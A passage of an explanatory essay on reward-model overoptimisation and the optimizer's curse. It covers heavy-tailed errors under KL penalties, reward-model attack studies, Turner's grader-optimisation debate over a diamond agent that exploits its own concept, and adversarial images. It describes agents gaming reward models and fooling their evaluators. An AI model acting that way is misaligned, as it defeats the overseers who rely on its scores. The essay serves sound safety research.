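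Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores under the original model are heavy-tailed, there are models with an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. For example, suppose the original model produces outputs that score above t with probability 1/t³. For t = 10,000, that probability is 10⁻¹². A new model that produces these outputs with probability 0.001, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average score by at least 10. Its KL divergence is about 0.001 × log(0.001/10⁻¹²), or 0.02 nats. With t = 1,000,000 and a probability of 0.00001, the gain is still at least 10, but the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats.

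This works because KL increases with the logarithm of how rare an output originally was, and in a heavy tail that logarithm grows more slowly than the score. With normal scores, the original probability is roughly exp(−t²/2), so the KL needed for the same gain of 10 rises with t, at about 5t nats.

If the true value is light-tailed, a model with almost no KL divergence from the original must have almost the same average true value. Together, the two results mean that a model can have an enormous score, a negligible penalty and no more true value than before training. This argument doesn't require the error to be independent of the true value.

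Training would not necessarily find such a model. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence would both grow, possibly with real gains. They are more pessimistic when developers cap the KL divergence, because a model that already has a huge score can then raise it most efficiently by making its rare exploits more extreme and letting the quality of its ordinary outputs fall. An earlier account of the result, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, notes that such a model would match the original almost all the time, so people who sampled its outputs might notice nothing. A commenter there replied that a model normally has to encounter extreme rewards during training to learn from them, and that developers could easily spot such outliers.

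When the tails are light and the error is independent, the penalty does not cause this problem. The best model under the penalty multiplies the original probability of each output by a factor proportional to exp(U/β), which is exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). Because V and X are independent, the distribution of V shifts exactly as it would without error. If V is standard normal, its average becomes 1/β, which rises without limit as developers relax the penalty. The argument holds for every β only if the tails of V and X both fall faster than any exponential.

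Best-of-n never makes an output more than n times as likely as before, which limits how much it can favour rare outputs. Raising a probability from 10⁻¹² to 0.001 would take at least a billion candidates. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, derive a corresponding limit on how fast best-of-n can inflate the score. But this limit doesn't guarantee that the selected output has any true value, and very hard selection can still be useless if the score's errors are heavy-tailed.

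### Are the scores of real evaluators heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from OpenAssistant and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. The OpenAssistant model's scores on random text looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores on Llama's text. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous, because their tail was heavier than a normal distribution's but compatible with an exponential distribution's.

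Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also ran a gradient-guided search for text that Starling would score highly. Their best text scored 2.24, and they give 0.33 as the average for Llama's own writing. But the probability of Llama producing that text is only about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A model that wrote it 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a KL divergence of 0.01 × (1,339.7 + log 0.01) = 13.35 nats. Its average score would rise by 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), or about 0.019. The paper reports 0.0257, which would be correct if Llama's average were −0.3329. Either way, the gain is tiny. Keeping only the top-scoring 1 in 630,000 of Llama's ordinary outputs would produce the same KL divergence.

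More recent reward models look similar on ordinary outputs. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) fits normal curves to the top 20% of scores that a Skywork reward model gave to a small language model's work on competition mathematics. The overall distributions were lopsided and had several peaks, but their upper tails fitted a normal curve closely.

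All of these studies measured the tail of the score, but the theorems are about the tail of the error. A light-tailed score suggests a light-tailed error, though in principle a heavy-tailed error could cancel against a heavy-tailed value. A larger problem is that the tail depends on which outputs the search can reach. Zhang and colleagues trained a language model to attack a Skywork reward model with meaningless token sequences, using an ordinary KL penalty. The upper tail of the scores became heavier than normal, while the outputs' scores under a second reward model first rose and then fell. The attacked reward model was frozen throughout, so only the search had changed.

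*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* predicts heavier tails in open-ended environments. An agent that exploits a bug in a physics simulator can collect thousands of times the normal reward, and wealth and financial returns are heavy-tailed even without cheating. If the value and the error are both heavy-tailed and depend on each other, no general conclusion holds, and an agent might obtain unlimited value, no value, or an unlimited loss.

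### When the error depends on the true value

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors seem to violate the independence their theory assumes. The theory predicts that true scores should not fall when reward models are light-tailed, as they appear to be. Kwa and colleagues use the violation to explain why Gao and colleagues saw true scores fall anyway. They also mention that the reward models in Gao and colleagues' study may have had heavier-tailed errors than the public ones.

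One critic of the model argued that assuming independence misses the main reason for worrying about proxies. People choose a proxy because it works in familiar circumstances, but it can lose all connection with the goal in unfamiliar ones. Smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world with far more mannequins than people. An expert's opinion of a research proposal is likewise good evidence unless the proposal contains manipulation too clever for the expert. Both failures depend on the circumstances, unlike random noise that affects every option alike. The diamond agent's error of 140 on cut glass is another example, since it is specific to glass under lamps and has little to do with errors about reactors.

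The theorems can fail if we assume only that the error averages zero at every true value and always has a light tail. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample. Let the true value V be standard normal. Let the error be normal with a variance of 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and let it be zero otherwise. This evaluator is at least as accurate everywhere as one with independent errors of variance 4, and it makes no errors on the best plans.

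They state that expected V goes to zero as the threshold rises, but a direct calculation gives a limit of one. Without error, a plan reaches a high threshold t only if V itself exceeds t, which has a probability of roughly exp(−t²/2). A plan with V between −1 and 1 needs an error of t − V, and the density of that error is proportional to exp(−(t − V)²/8). This is far larger than exp(−t²/2) when t is high, so nearly all the accepted plans come from the noisy region. Within that region, expanding the square produces a factor of exp(tV/4), which favours plans near the upper edge, V = 1, more strongly as t rises. The theorem by Gui and colleagues for bounded values and normal errors gives the same limit.

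| Threshold t | Expected V, independent error | Expected V, error only when V is between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 2.09 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 4.05 | 0.77 |

The weaker assumption still fails after the correction. V keeps growing when errors are independent, whereas with the more accurate evaluator its limit is at most one. Between mild selection and that limit, V loses more than half of what it had gained. Independent errors give better results partly because excellent plans are overrated as often and as much as mediocre ones. When excellent plans are scored accurately, mediocre plans with large errors are selected instead.

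Evaluators of language models show a similar pattern on tasks with checkable answers. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. Correct answers had higher scores on average, but with most of the reward models the scores of wrong answers were more spread out. If both sets of scores are normal, the highest score among many answers is roughly the mean plus √(2 log n) standard deviations. The wrong answers therefore catch up at about

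n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and c and w stand for correct and wrong. Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, the crossover comes at about 7 candidates. If it is 1.25, it comes at about 3,000. As n grows beyond this point, the chance of choosing a correct answer falls towards zero, which is worse than choosing at random, and no heavy tail is involved.

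Gui and colleagues prove a more general version. If the error is normally distributed but its variance depends on the true value, extreme selection ends up choosing items with whichever true value has the noisiest scores, however bad that value is. They also tested 13 reward models on five tasks. In only six of the 65 combinations, all involving writing code, did the top eighth of scores contain a smaller share of correct answers than the whole pool.

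### How true value can fall below its starting point

The error can depend on true value in a subtler way than a difference in spread. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every true value, yet harder selection drives expected V to minus infinity. Only the rate at which large errors become rare varies. For the best options, the density of an error of size x falls roughly as x⁻⁵, and for the worst it falls almost as slowly as x⁻⁴. At a high enough threshold, the worst options are therefore the most likely to have an error large enough to pass. Expected V falls very slowly, roughly in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the threshold. But tests of this evaluator for bias and typical error would find nothing wrong at any level of quality.

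In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, selecting harder pushes the true value of the chosen option towards zero, and does so faster when the error has a lighter power-law tail. The true value is never negative, and large errors occur mainly when it is close to zero. With a lighter tail, an error of a given size implies a smaller true value. Predicting the effect of selecting harder therefore requires knowing which options produce the large errors, as well as the overall tail of the error.

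True value can also fall without randomness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, consider a person who cares about several attributes but gives an agent an objective that mentions only some of them. All the attributes draw on limited resources. In their example, the designers of a content recommendation system value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement.

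As an invented example, suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total value of 18. At first the system can raise its proxy, the sum of revenue and engagement, with little sacrifice, and total value peaks at 20, when all four attributes are at 5. The proxy can still rise from 10 to 14.1 if the system pushes revenue and engagement to 7.07 each and the other two to zero, but total value then falls to 14.1, well below where it started. In the notation of U = V + X, the error X is minus the sum of diversity and well-being, so it grows as they shrink.

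Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under certain conditions the loss has no limit. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable (formally, for every utility level, the feasible states with at least that utility must form a compact set). Diminishing returns combined with costs that don't vanish are enough to meet this condition. Second, it must be possible for an attribute that the proxy omits to fall far enough. Optimising any proxy that leaves something out then eventually pushes total value below any given level, whichever optimisation method the agent uses.

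The model's weak point is its assumption about resources. While an agent has spare resources, or can find improvements that benefit everything at once, raising the proxy need not harm the rest. In this model, the harm comes from pushing the proxy to the limit of what is feasible. The model also deals with things the objective leaves out, such as the safety of people near the diamond agent's reactor. The cut-glass plan fails for a different reason, which is that the agent misjudges the one thing it does pursue, and a real agent could have both problems.

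### What to measure in a real agent

Nobody can apply these theorems to the diamond agent without knowing the joint distribution of its errors and its true results. That distribution can't be estimated from the scores alone, however many there are. Researchers would need to take plans from the agent's own planner, score them with its concept, and measure how much diamond each plan delivers. The sample would need to include many high-scoring plans, because hard selection picks those.

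Gui and colleagues give a convenient way to use such data. Let Q(u) be the average true value of plans at score percentile u. The expected true value of the best of n plans is then

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du

with u running from 0 to 1. The weight n uⁿ⁻¹ is the density of the winning percentile, the same one that gave the KL formula for best-of-n. If Q rises all the way to the top, more search never hurts. If it turns down near the top, the true value may peak at some n and then decline. With 64 candidates, nearly half of the weight already lies in the top 1% of scores, so an evaluator can be accurate on average and still mislead a modest search.

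The curve's reliability depends on the sample behind it, and a sample of a thousand plans contains almost no information about the best of a million. El-Mhamdi and Hoang list diagnosing tails as an open problem, partly because people often have only a biased sample of errors and can't easily tell whether those errors depend on the true value. The sampled plans must also come from the search the agent actually uses. An agent that improves its plans step by step may reach kinds of plan that independent sampling almost never produces, just as the attack on the Skywork reward model reached meaningless text.

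Researchers would also have to find out how the agent turns scores into choices. Every result here assumes that a higher score makes a plan more likely to be chosen, however high the score already is. The model may not fit at all if the agent's concepts shape which plans it thinks of but aren't used to rank the finished plans.

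## Would an agent search for inputs that fool its own values?

An agent with ten possible actions at each step has 10¹⁰⁰ possible plans of a hundred steps. If the diamond agent could score all of these with its diamond concept, it would carry out the highest-scoring plan, whether or not that plan led to diamonds. Turner, who devised the raffle example, thinks such an agent would almost certainly exploit its own concept. He and Garrett Baker give three ways of scoring plans for diamonds, and suggest how a plan might score highly on each without giving the designers what they wanted.

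| How the agent scores a plan | How a plan might exploit the score |
|---|---|
| People with enhanced abilities spend 5,000 years working out how many diamonds the plan would produce within a century | The plan includes actions that impair these people's minds, so they stop early and report a huge number |
| A model predicts the world in 100 years, and a simple formula counts the diamonds in it | The plan produces diamonds that last only until the count, or takes advantage of an error in the model or the formula |
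| The agent's own diamond concept responds to the predicted outcome | The plan produces objects that activate the concept more strongly than diamonds do |

The diamond agent uses the method in the bottom row. The people in the top row are far better judges, but a search over all plans includes the plans that would make their judgement fail. Automatically rejecting suspicious plans doesn't help much, because the rule for spotting them must also work on every plan. *Don’t align agents to evaluations of plans* (Turner, 2022) allows a trivial exception. A rule that gives one point for sitting on a chair and chewing gum in an exact way, and nothing for anything else, can't be exploited. But to write such a rule, the designers must already know the plan they want, and they would build a diamond agent because it might think of plans that they can't.

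### Caring about diamonds or about evaluations

Turner and Baker illustrate the danger with a parable about a mother whose son is neglecting his schoolwork. In one version, she makes him care about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well, and they call him evaluation-child. In the other, she makes him care about working hard and behaving well, and they call him value-child.

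At first the two boys behave alike. Then evaluation-child, who judges plans using a mental model of his mother, starts to pick up her biases. She has a crush on the gym teacher, so the model gives slightly higher ratings to plans that involve spending time near him. As evaluation-child gets smarter, he studies the model. He might discover that if he writes strange symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees, it returns a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. That is the best plan he has ever found, by the only standard he cares about. Value-child could make the same discovery, but he would have no reason to act on it, because the symbols don't help him work hard.

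Turner calls evaluation-child's kind of motivation grader-optimisation, meaning that the agent mainly aims for a high output from some evaluation procedure. The procedure can be inside the agent's own head, and the agent doesn't have to tamper with anything. In values-execution, by contrast, values influence the agent's decisions, but the agent doesn't aim to activate them. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend a day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using an evaluation, but he isn't a grader-optimiser. He would be one if his only goal in life were to find the plan he would rate as most fun.

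*Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* has a short quiz on identifying grader-optimisers. In one story, Bill finds that someone has stolen his diamonds, and he decides how long to think about the theft before acting. In the other, Bill wants only to believe that he has diamonds, so he studies neuroscience to learn how to delude himself. Only the second Bill is a grader-optimiser. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an agent of similar intelligence trying to exploit it, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the agent.

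### Values that steer the search

The argmax argument assumes that the diamond agent's values work like a scoreboard. Turner instead thinks of a value as a collection of influences on decisions, each active only in certain situations. He calls this collection a shard. His example is a person who values candy. One part of the shard makes them reach for candy they can see, another sets the goal of getting some when they are hungry and low on sugar, and a third makes them salivate when they hear the word. If they stopped salivating at the word, they would still value candy. Two people with slightly different concepts of candy can also both end up eating plenty of it.

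On this view, a value can be imperfect without being dangerous, because it only has to work in the situations where it influences a decision. Turner accepts that a search for whatever most strongly activated a person's candy shard would probably find an adversarial input instead of a future full of candy. But a person who values candy doesn't run that search. The shard directs their planning towards shops and kitchens, and high activation is a side effect.

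The next step in the argument is that a sufficiently reflective agent chooses what to think about as well as what to do. Charles Foster, in a comment on the argmax argument, points out that an argmax agent considers what would happen if it carried out a given plan, but never what would happen if it used a given method to generate plans. If it considered the method too, it would predict that an exhaustive search would find a plan that fools its evaluator and produces few diamonds, so it would drop that method.

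In Turner's version, the diamond agent could either improve its methods of synthesising diamonds or look for plans that involve simulating hostile superintelligences. Those superintelligences might trick it into believing that the simulation makes a lot of diamonds. The agent's world model predicts that being tricked doesn't lead to diamonds, so the diamond shard favours thinking about synthesis, and the agent never examines the plan that would have fooled it.

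Vivek Hebbar describes how an evaluator could reject a search that would exploit it. Suppose the agent treats its evaluator as an approximation to an ideal measure of what it cares about. It can then use the evaluator to rate the plan "search widely and do whatever scores highest". If the evaluator accounts for its own errors, it will give this plan a low rating, because the search can be expected to find those errors. Turner agrees that an agent can reason like this, but he doesn't think people have an ideal measure in addition to their shards.

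Turner concedes that no agent can avoid the optimizer's curse in every case. He argues that it needn't be severe, because an agent only slightly overestimates the plans it actually considers. If he compares three research projects while he is in a bad mood, he may choose the wrong one, but he doesn't expect the mistake to kill him. He says he usually considers at most three plans, and that most of the selection happens earlier, through the habits that determine which plans come to mind.

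He also accepts that value-child can make serious mistakes. The commenter tailcalled imagines value-child reading some popular neuroscience, concluding that brain surgery would make him more hardworking, and asking a friend to operate. This plan scores highly because value-child's world model is wrong, and it might kill him. Turner replies that value-child found the plan by accident and would have wanted to avoid the error, whereas evaluation-child looks for errors on purpose.

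Turner's own theory includes another route to exploitation. An agent may have several shards that compete for control of its decisions. For example, a person who desires luxury might consider buying a golden laptop and justify it as a way to stimulate the economy and so help people. The desire for luxury has shaped the plan to activate the person's desire to help others, which is roughly motivated reasoning. Turner expects this to stop once an agent is smart enough to reach a compromise between its values. Until then, part of the agent's search favours plans that activate one of its concepts more strongly, even though no shard is trying to fool itself.

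### Who decides what counts as a mistake?

The reflection argument works well for the overpressured reactor. A burst reactor is a failure by the agent's own standards, so the agent has reason to check its predictions about reactors. The hall of cut glass is different, because the agent's concept of diamond includes the glass. If the agent asks whether the plan will lead to many diamonds, it uses that same concept to answer and concludes that it will.

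Steven Byrnes made this objection in a comment to Turner. If an agent's idea of diamond differs from its programmer's, the programmer will see the agent exploiting an edge case, while the agent will see itself finding a clever way to make lots of diamonds. Byrnes argued that Turner's description seems free of conflict only because it leaves out the programmer. He also suspected that Turner's real objection was to simple, unchanging graders that face an enormous range of plans. After the two talked, Turner attributed the apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing and added the definition of grader-optimisation given above.

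In a comment on *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah describes how an agent might learn a faulty value. Trainers might reward it for a plan that produced pictures of diamonds because they mistook the pictures for real diamonds. They might also reward it for thinking about "pretty, transparent rocks" when this did lead to diamonds, and the agent could later fill the universe with clear quartz. Shah agrees with Turner that losing one small part of a shard needn't ruin a value. He worries about a shard that points at the wrong thing, because on Turner's account shards direct the agent's optimisation.

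Turner responds that such an agent has different values from its designers. A child who likes mocha when the parent likes latte isn't searching for errors in the parent's taste. So if the quartz agent would make quartz even without a wide search, it is an example of a wrong goal rather than the optimizer's curse, though the designers don't get their diamonds in either case.

In another online debate, a critic of Turner's argument invented "Liemonds", fake diamonds that are much easier to make than real ones and that the agent values as if they were real. A reflective agent is deciding whether to simulate superintelligences, research diamonds or research Liemonds. Reflection leads it to reject the superintelligences because they might manipulate it, but doesn't stop it from choosing Liemonds, since it can make many more of them.

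A defender of Turner's view answered that the agent would have no reason to think of Liemonds. In training, it learned ways of getting diamonds, and these don't lead to Liemonds by accident. When it wants more diamonds, it will consult books, experts and jewellers, and what it learns will help it make real diamonds and may also correct its concept of a diamond. It doesn't give its planner the goal "maximise the output of my value function".

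The critic replied that intelligent agents think of things that weren't in their training. People who value saving lives have considered uploading minds to computers, though nothing in human evolution involved lives of that kind. The two agreed that an agent that chose among all possible futures by score would need a value function without exploitable errors. They disagreed about whether an intelligent learned planner resembles that agent. The defender compared the planner to a procedure that draws 10,000 pictures from a model that generates faces and keeps the five that a face classifier rates highest. He would bet that all five would be faces, since the generator rarely produces anything that would fool the classifier.

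Under the analogy, the agent's safety depends on which plans it generates. The small number of plans Turner describes does not make the agent safe by itself, and Shah, in a comment, considers several reasons why it might. The agent could stay close to plans that have worked before, which would help for a while, but people will eventually want new plans. Its plans could come from some safe subset, but somebody would have to specify that subset and explain why the agent stays inside it. Its values could select the plans, but then those values have to be right. Or it might not select strongly among plans, in which case it probably isn't very capable.

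### Could a grader-optimiser reflect too?

If reflection protects value-child, it might protect an agent with a grader too. Shah gives the example of an agent that values diamonds and has found a manufacturing process that uses less energy but introduces impurities. The agent must decide how impure a stone can be before it stops being a diamond. The process would save a lot of energy across many factories, so the agent has a strong incentive to accept it. Shah argues that one could describe this agent as searching for errors in its concept of diamond while also strengthening the concept against its own search. Turner finds the same conflict in grader-optimisers.

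Shah also questions whether grader-optimisers work against their own interests. An agent that cares only about a grader's output makes no mistake when it finds a plan that the grader overrates, because it has no other standard by which that output could be wrong. The Bill who wants to believe that he has diamonds has a coherent goal, and he might protect it carefully. For example, before putting electrodes in his brain, he might check whether the person who felt the satisfaction afterwards would still be him.

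Reflection therefore protects whatever the agent cares about. It makes evaluation-child better at exploiting his mother's judgement and value-child better at working hard, so Turner's distinction still matters for errors in a grader that the agent is trying to satisfy, but much less for errors in the value itself. A reflective diamond agent can discover that its concept is wrong about glass only if it treats the concept as a guide to something else, such as the material jewellers call diamond, and has evidence about that material that the concept ignores.

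Another commenter argued that values-execution is still easier to get right. Designers who give an agent a value can get that value wrong. If they instead make the agent care about evaluations, they run the same risk and add a gap between "diamonds" and "what the grader rates as diamonds". Shah replied that one large gap may be worse than two small ones. He added that graders have the advantage of not requiring designers to decide what they value before training. A grader that is uncertain whether people want diamonds or sapphires can give its highest rating to a plan that helps them find out.

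### A planner that accepts small improvements

Turner sketched pseudocode for an agent like value-child. The agent starts with a plan to do nothing. A generative model then suggests five changes to the plan, and the agent accepts the first one that its diamond shard predicts will lead to more diamonds. It repeats this with the new plan until the model can't suggest an improvement. The printed code mistakenly predicts the consequences of the old plan instead of the changed one, so it would never accept a change. Turner says the sketch leaves a lot out.

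Shah asked why this loop isn't itself a grader-optimiser, since the changes seem meant only to raise the diamond shard's output. Turner compared the loop to gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks. Each step reduces the network's error, but the process as a whole doesn't find the network with the least possible error. He admitted he was still somewhat confused about exactly where to draw the line between grader-optimisers and other agents.

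A simple calculation shows how far the loop can drift. Suppose that each suggested change alters the plan's real yield by a normally distributed amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 kilogram. It also alters the error in the plan's score by an independent amount with the same distribution. The agent accepts the change if the two add up to more than zero, which happens half the time. The sum has a standard deviation of √2, and the average of its positive values is

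√2 × √(2/π) ≈ 1.13

On average, each accepted change appears to add 1.13 kilograms. By symmetry, half of this is real and half is error. After 100 accepted changes, the score has risen by about 113 kilograms, but the yield has risen by only about 56.

The agent will have considered only about 200 changes to get this far. But if their effects simply add up, keeping each change that raises the score produces the highest-scoring of all 2²⁰⁰ (more than 10⁶⁰) possible combinations, without listing them. Real changes interact, and errors may partly cancel, so a real planner would usually fall short of the best combination. Even so, a planner that accepts the first improvement it finds each time can still be searching strongly.

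The agent has also gained 56 kilograms of real diamond, so its search has been worthwhile up to this point. Suppose that the real improvements then run out, and every further change would reduce the yield by 0.5 kilograms, while the errors stay as large as before. A change still looks like an improvement 31% of the time, so 84% of batches of five contain at least one that the agent will accept. Each accepted change raises the score by 0.64 kilograms on average and lowers the yield by 0.5. After 113 of these changes, the agent has lost all the real diamond it had gained, although its score has risen by another 72 kilograms.

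A reflective check could catch this at several points in the loop. The generative model might not produce the kinds of changes that the agent misjudges. The agent could also require a larger predicted improvement. If it accepted only changes that appeared to add at least 2 kilograms, a harmful change would pass in only 3% of batches. But the same rule would reject all five changes in about two-thirds of batches even at the start, when half of all changes are real improvements. To set the threshold sensibly, the agent needs to know how large its errors are and roughly how many good changes remain.

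The agent could also carry out part of the plan and look at the results. Turner's loop does run plans as it goes, which would reveal an overpressured reactor. But it wouldn't reveal the cut glass if the agent judged the finished hall with the same concept it used to imagine it. The pseudocode contains no separate check of this kind. It tests only whether the diamond shard prefers the predicted consequences of a change, so any reflection has to come from the world model or the generative model.

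Turner's argument relies heavily on the generative model. He told Shah that a planner and an evaluator aren't interchangeable parts, because the same training shapes both. An agent rewarded for satisfying a diamond grader will have learned tricks for satisfying graders and might well suggest studying how its grader works, while an agent rewarded for getting diamonds will have learned about diamonds. Shah answered that this makes safety depend on what happened in training, whereas the original argument was about how the agent's motivation works.

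### People as evidence

Turner also draws on how people care about each other. Most of the essay that contains the raffle is an imaginary conversation between him and Yudkowsky about whether Turner could safely become far more intelligent. Turner has an imperfect idea of what his brother wants. If powerful optimisation always ruined imperfect values, a much smarter Turner who tried to help his brother would create a future his brother hated. Turner doesn't believe he would do this. He can imagine being offered a change to his mind that would lead him to harm his brother, and he knows he would refuse it.

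Turner also imagines his brother having unlimited power. If the argument about imperfect values were right, either his brother must care about him perfectly or he would create a future Turner found worthless. Turner finds both implausible, so he concludes that something is wrong with the argument. He admits that if he rated a vast number of ways to improve himself and chose the top one, it might well be worse than doing nothing. But he knows this is a bad way to choose, so he wouldn't use it.

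In the conversation, Yudkowsky replies that evolution built people to care about their relatives. Turner objects that this explains where the mechanism came from but not how it avoids the curse. Yudkowsky then says that people don't search powerfully enough to encounter the severe form of the curse. Turner wrote this reply himself and says he doesn't know whether the real Yudkowsky would endorse it. He objects that it doesn't explain what makes a search powerful or why a capable AI would need to search that way.

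However, the second reply is consistent with how the optimizer's curse works. Someone who considers three plans will rarely meet one that fools them, and their good record is little evidence of what would happen with a million. People also get feedback. Turner's brother can complain if Turner's help is making him miserable, whereas a diamond agent surrounded by glass may get no such correction. The brother argument does show that an imperfect value can produce good results in a mind that searches as people do, but Turner's introspection is weaker evidence about minds that search far more.

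Turner wrote the conversation in August 2022. When he published it later, he warned that its presentation was somewhat confused and that he had since understood the problem better. He also said he might have passed too quickly over how hard it would be for people to become more intelligent while keeping their values. He still thought the main point should stand.

The researcher Wei Dai drew the opposite lesson from people, who regularly join cults or adopt destructive ideologies even though they consider few plans and can reflect on their own thinking. Turner replied that most of these cases resemble an outside attack, because other people craft the ideas to win followers. Wei Dai answered that many harmful philosophies come from people sincerely trying to answer hard questions, and Turner accepted that dangerous ideas might be more common than he had thought. Wei Dai also argued that an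 AI as capable as a society might have to search as much as a society does, and so would come across as many dangerous ideas.

The two also disagreed about whether argmax helps an AI compete. Wei Dai expects an AI that takes the argmax, or comes close to it, to beat an otherwise equal AI that doesn't, so developers may not be free to choose one that optimises less hard. Turner thinks argmax is a handicap, because an agent that examines every plan must spend effort resisting the ones that would manipulate it, while a wiser agent avoids searching for them.

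### Searching at decision time or acting from training

Whether the argmax argument applies to an agent also depends on when the agent optimises. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (Millidge, 2022) applies a distinction from statistics to AI systems. A direct optimiser searches for the best solution to each problem it faces, for example by assessing the utility of many possible courses of action and choosing the best. An amortised optimiser has learned a mapping from problems to solutions, so it can produce an answer without a new search.

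"Amortised" means that work is spread over many uses. *Tutorial on amortized optimization for learning to optimize over continuous domains* (2022) explains that a system that repeatedly solves similar problems can learn to predict their solutions from what the problems have in common. A fully amortised method outputs its prediction as the solution. A semi-amortised method also uses the objective, for example to improve an initial prediction.

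A fully amortised diamond agent would walk into a workshop and turn on the reactor because it learned to do that in similar workshops. It wouldn't imagine and score plans, so it couldn't discover the cut-glass plan through a wide search. However, its training was an optimisation process. If the trainers' reward counted glass as diamond, and the agent happened to make glass during training, it may have learned to make glass whenever it can. In that case the exploitation took place in training, against the trainers' grader, and the finished agent only repeats it.

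Many systems combine the two. AlphaGo, the Go program from Google DeepMind, used one trained network to suggest promising moves and another to judge positions, and it searched through possible continuations before choosing a move. The trained networks reduce the computation the search needs by ruling out most of the options. They may also make the search safer, if the options they rule out include those the evaluator misjudges. Turner's value-child is a similar hybrid, in which habits suggest a few plans and values choose between them.

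A language model is mainly an amortised optimiser. For each token, a word or part of a word, it runs a fixed amount of computation using what it learned in training. But language-model agents now also write out their reasoning, propose and compare several approaches, run tests and revise their plans. Some systems also use best-of-n. These agents therefore do some direct optimisation, although a trained policy decides which options they consider and how long they continue.

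Some search might also happen inside the network. In the online discussion of this distinction, one participant doubted that direct optimisation needs an explicit loop, because a network might do something close to a search in a single pass. The Sokoban agent studied by Bush and colleagues partly supports this concern, because it learned to form and revise plans without a built-in planner. An agent's written reasoning may therefore show only some of the options it compares.

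### What each side would expect to see

Both sides expect a search over all possible plans to exploit a flawed concept. They expect different things from a trained agent that controls its own planning. Several experiments could separate them:

| Experiment | If the agent's search exploits its concept | If its values only steer the search |
|---|---|---|
| Give the agent more time to plan | Predicted yield keeps rising, while real yield levels off and then falls | Real yield doesn't fall, because the agent stops or stays with plans that it can judge |
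| Make a cheap lookalike available that the concept rates above diamond | The agent switches to the lookalike once its search is wide enough | The agent keeps suggesting ways to get diamonds, and rarely thinks of the lookalike |
| Train one agent to get diamonds and another to satisfy a diamond grader | Both exploit errors as they become more capable | Only the agent trained on the grader looks for ways to fool it |

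In the first experiment, the agent has to decide how to use the extra time. If engineers force it to generate a million plans and carry out the highest-scoring one, they remove the choice that Turner's argument relies on. A fall in yield would then confirm the optimizer's curse without showing what the agent would have done by itself. If the agent is free to choose and stops after three plans, the experimenters still need to know whether it foresaw the danger or lacked the ability to search further. To find out, they could tell it that its concept overrates glass and see whether it becomes more careful with glass while still searching widely among other plans.

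The lookalike experiment also needs a control to rule out a wrong goal. The experimenters should use a concept that works well on ordinary plans and check that the agent gets real diamonds when it searches only a little. They also need a lookalike that the agent could make and that activates the concept more strongly than real diamonds do. If no such object exists, more search can't lead the agent to one, whichever side is right about its motives.

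## Do inputs exist that activate a concept more strongly than the real thing?

Researchers who can read an image classifier's weights can usually construct an input that activates one of its concepts more strongly than real examples do. The standard method is activation maximisation.

Training a classifier means holding the images fixed and adjusting the network's weights. Activation maximisation holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image. The researcher chooses a target, such as a single unit inside the network or the score for the class "cat", and starts from an image of random noise. The network computes the target's activation a(x) for the current image x. Backpropagation, which works out how a network's output depends on each number that went into it, then gives the gradient ∇a(x). For every pixel, the gradient indicates whether making it slightly brighter would raise or lower the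 activation, and by how much. The researcher moves all the pixels a small step η in the direction that raises it,

x ← x + η ∇a(x)

and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. The process climbs to a nearby peak, which needn't be the highest one. To beat the real thing, it only has to reach a peak above the activation that real cats produce.

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune used this method and an evolutionary search, which mutates images and keeps the mutants that a network classifies more confidently. On a network trained to read handwritten digits, fewer than 50 generations produced images of static for all ten digits, each classified as its digit with at least 99.99% confidence. The thousand classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, were harder. Mutating pixels independently for 20,000 generations gave a median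 confidence across classes of only about 22%, although images for 45 classes reached 99%. Building images from regular patterns instead raised the median to 88%, close to the network's confidence on real photographs.

The image for "school bus" was a set of yellow and black stripes, with no wheels or windows. A classifier learns to tell buses from 999 other classes, so it needs only the features that set buses apart, and an image can contain those features without showing a bus. In many of the images, removing some of the repeated elements slightly lowered the network's confidence, so the extra copies had been raising it.

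Confidence can't exceed 100%, so these figures show that static can do as well as a photograph, but not how much better it can do. To measure that, researchers look at activations inside the network, which have no such ceiling. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert maximised the activations of individual units in an ImageNet classifier. With no restrictions, the optimisation filled the image with fine, meaningless texture that strongly activated the unit. They obtained their well-known pictures of eyes, fur and buildings by restricting the search. For example, they penalised fine detail, or shifted and rotated the image slightly at each step so that only patterns that survived these changes could score well. Whether a unit's "best" image was recognisable therefore depended on how they searched.

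### Features that predict well but break easily

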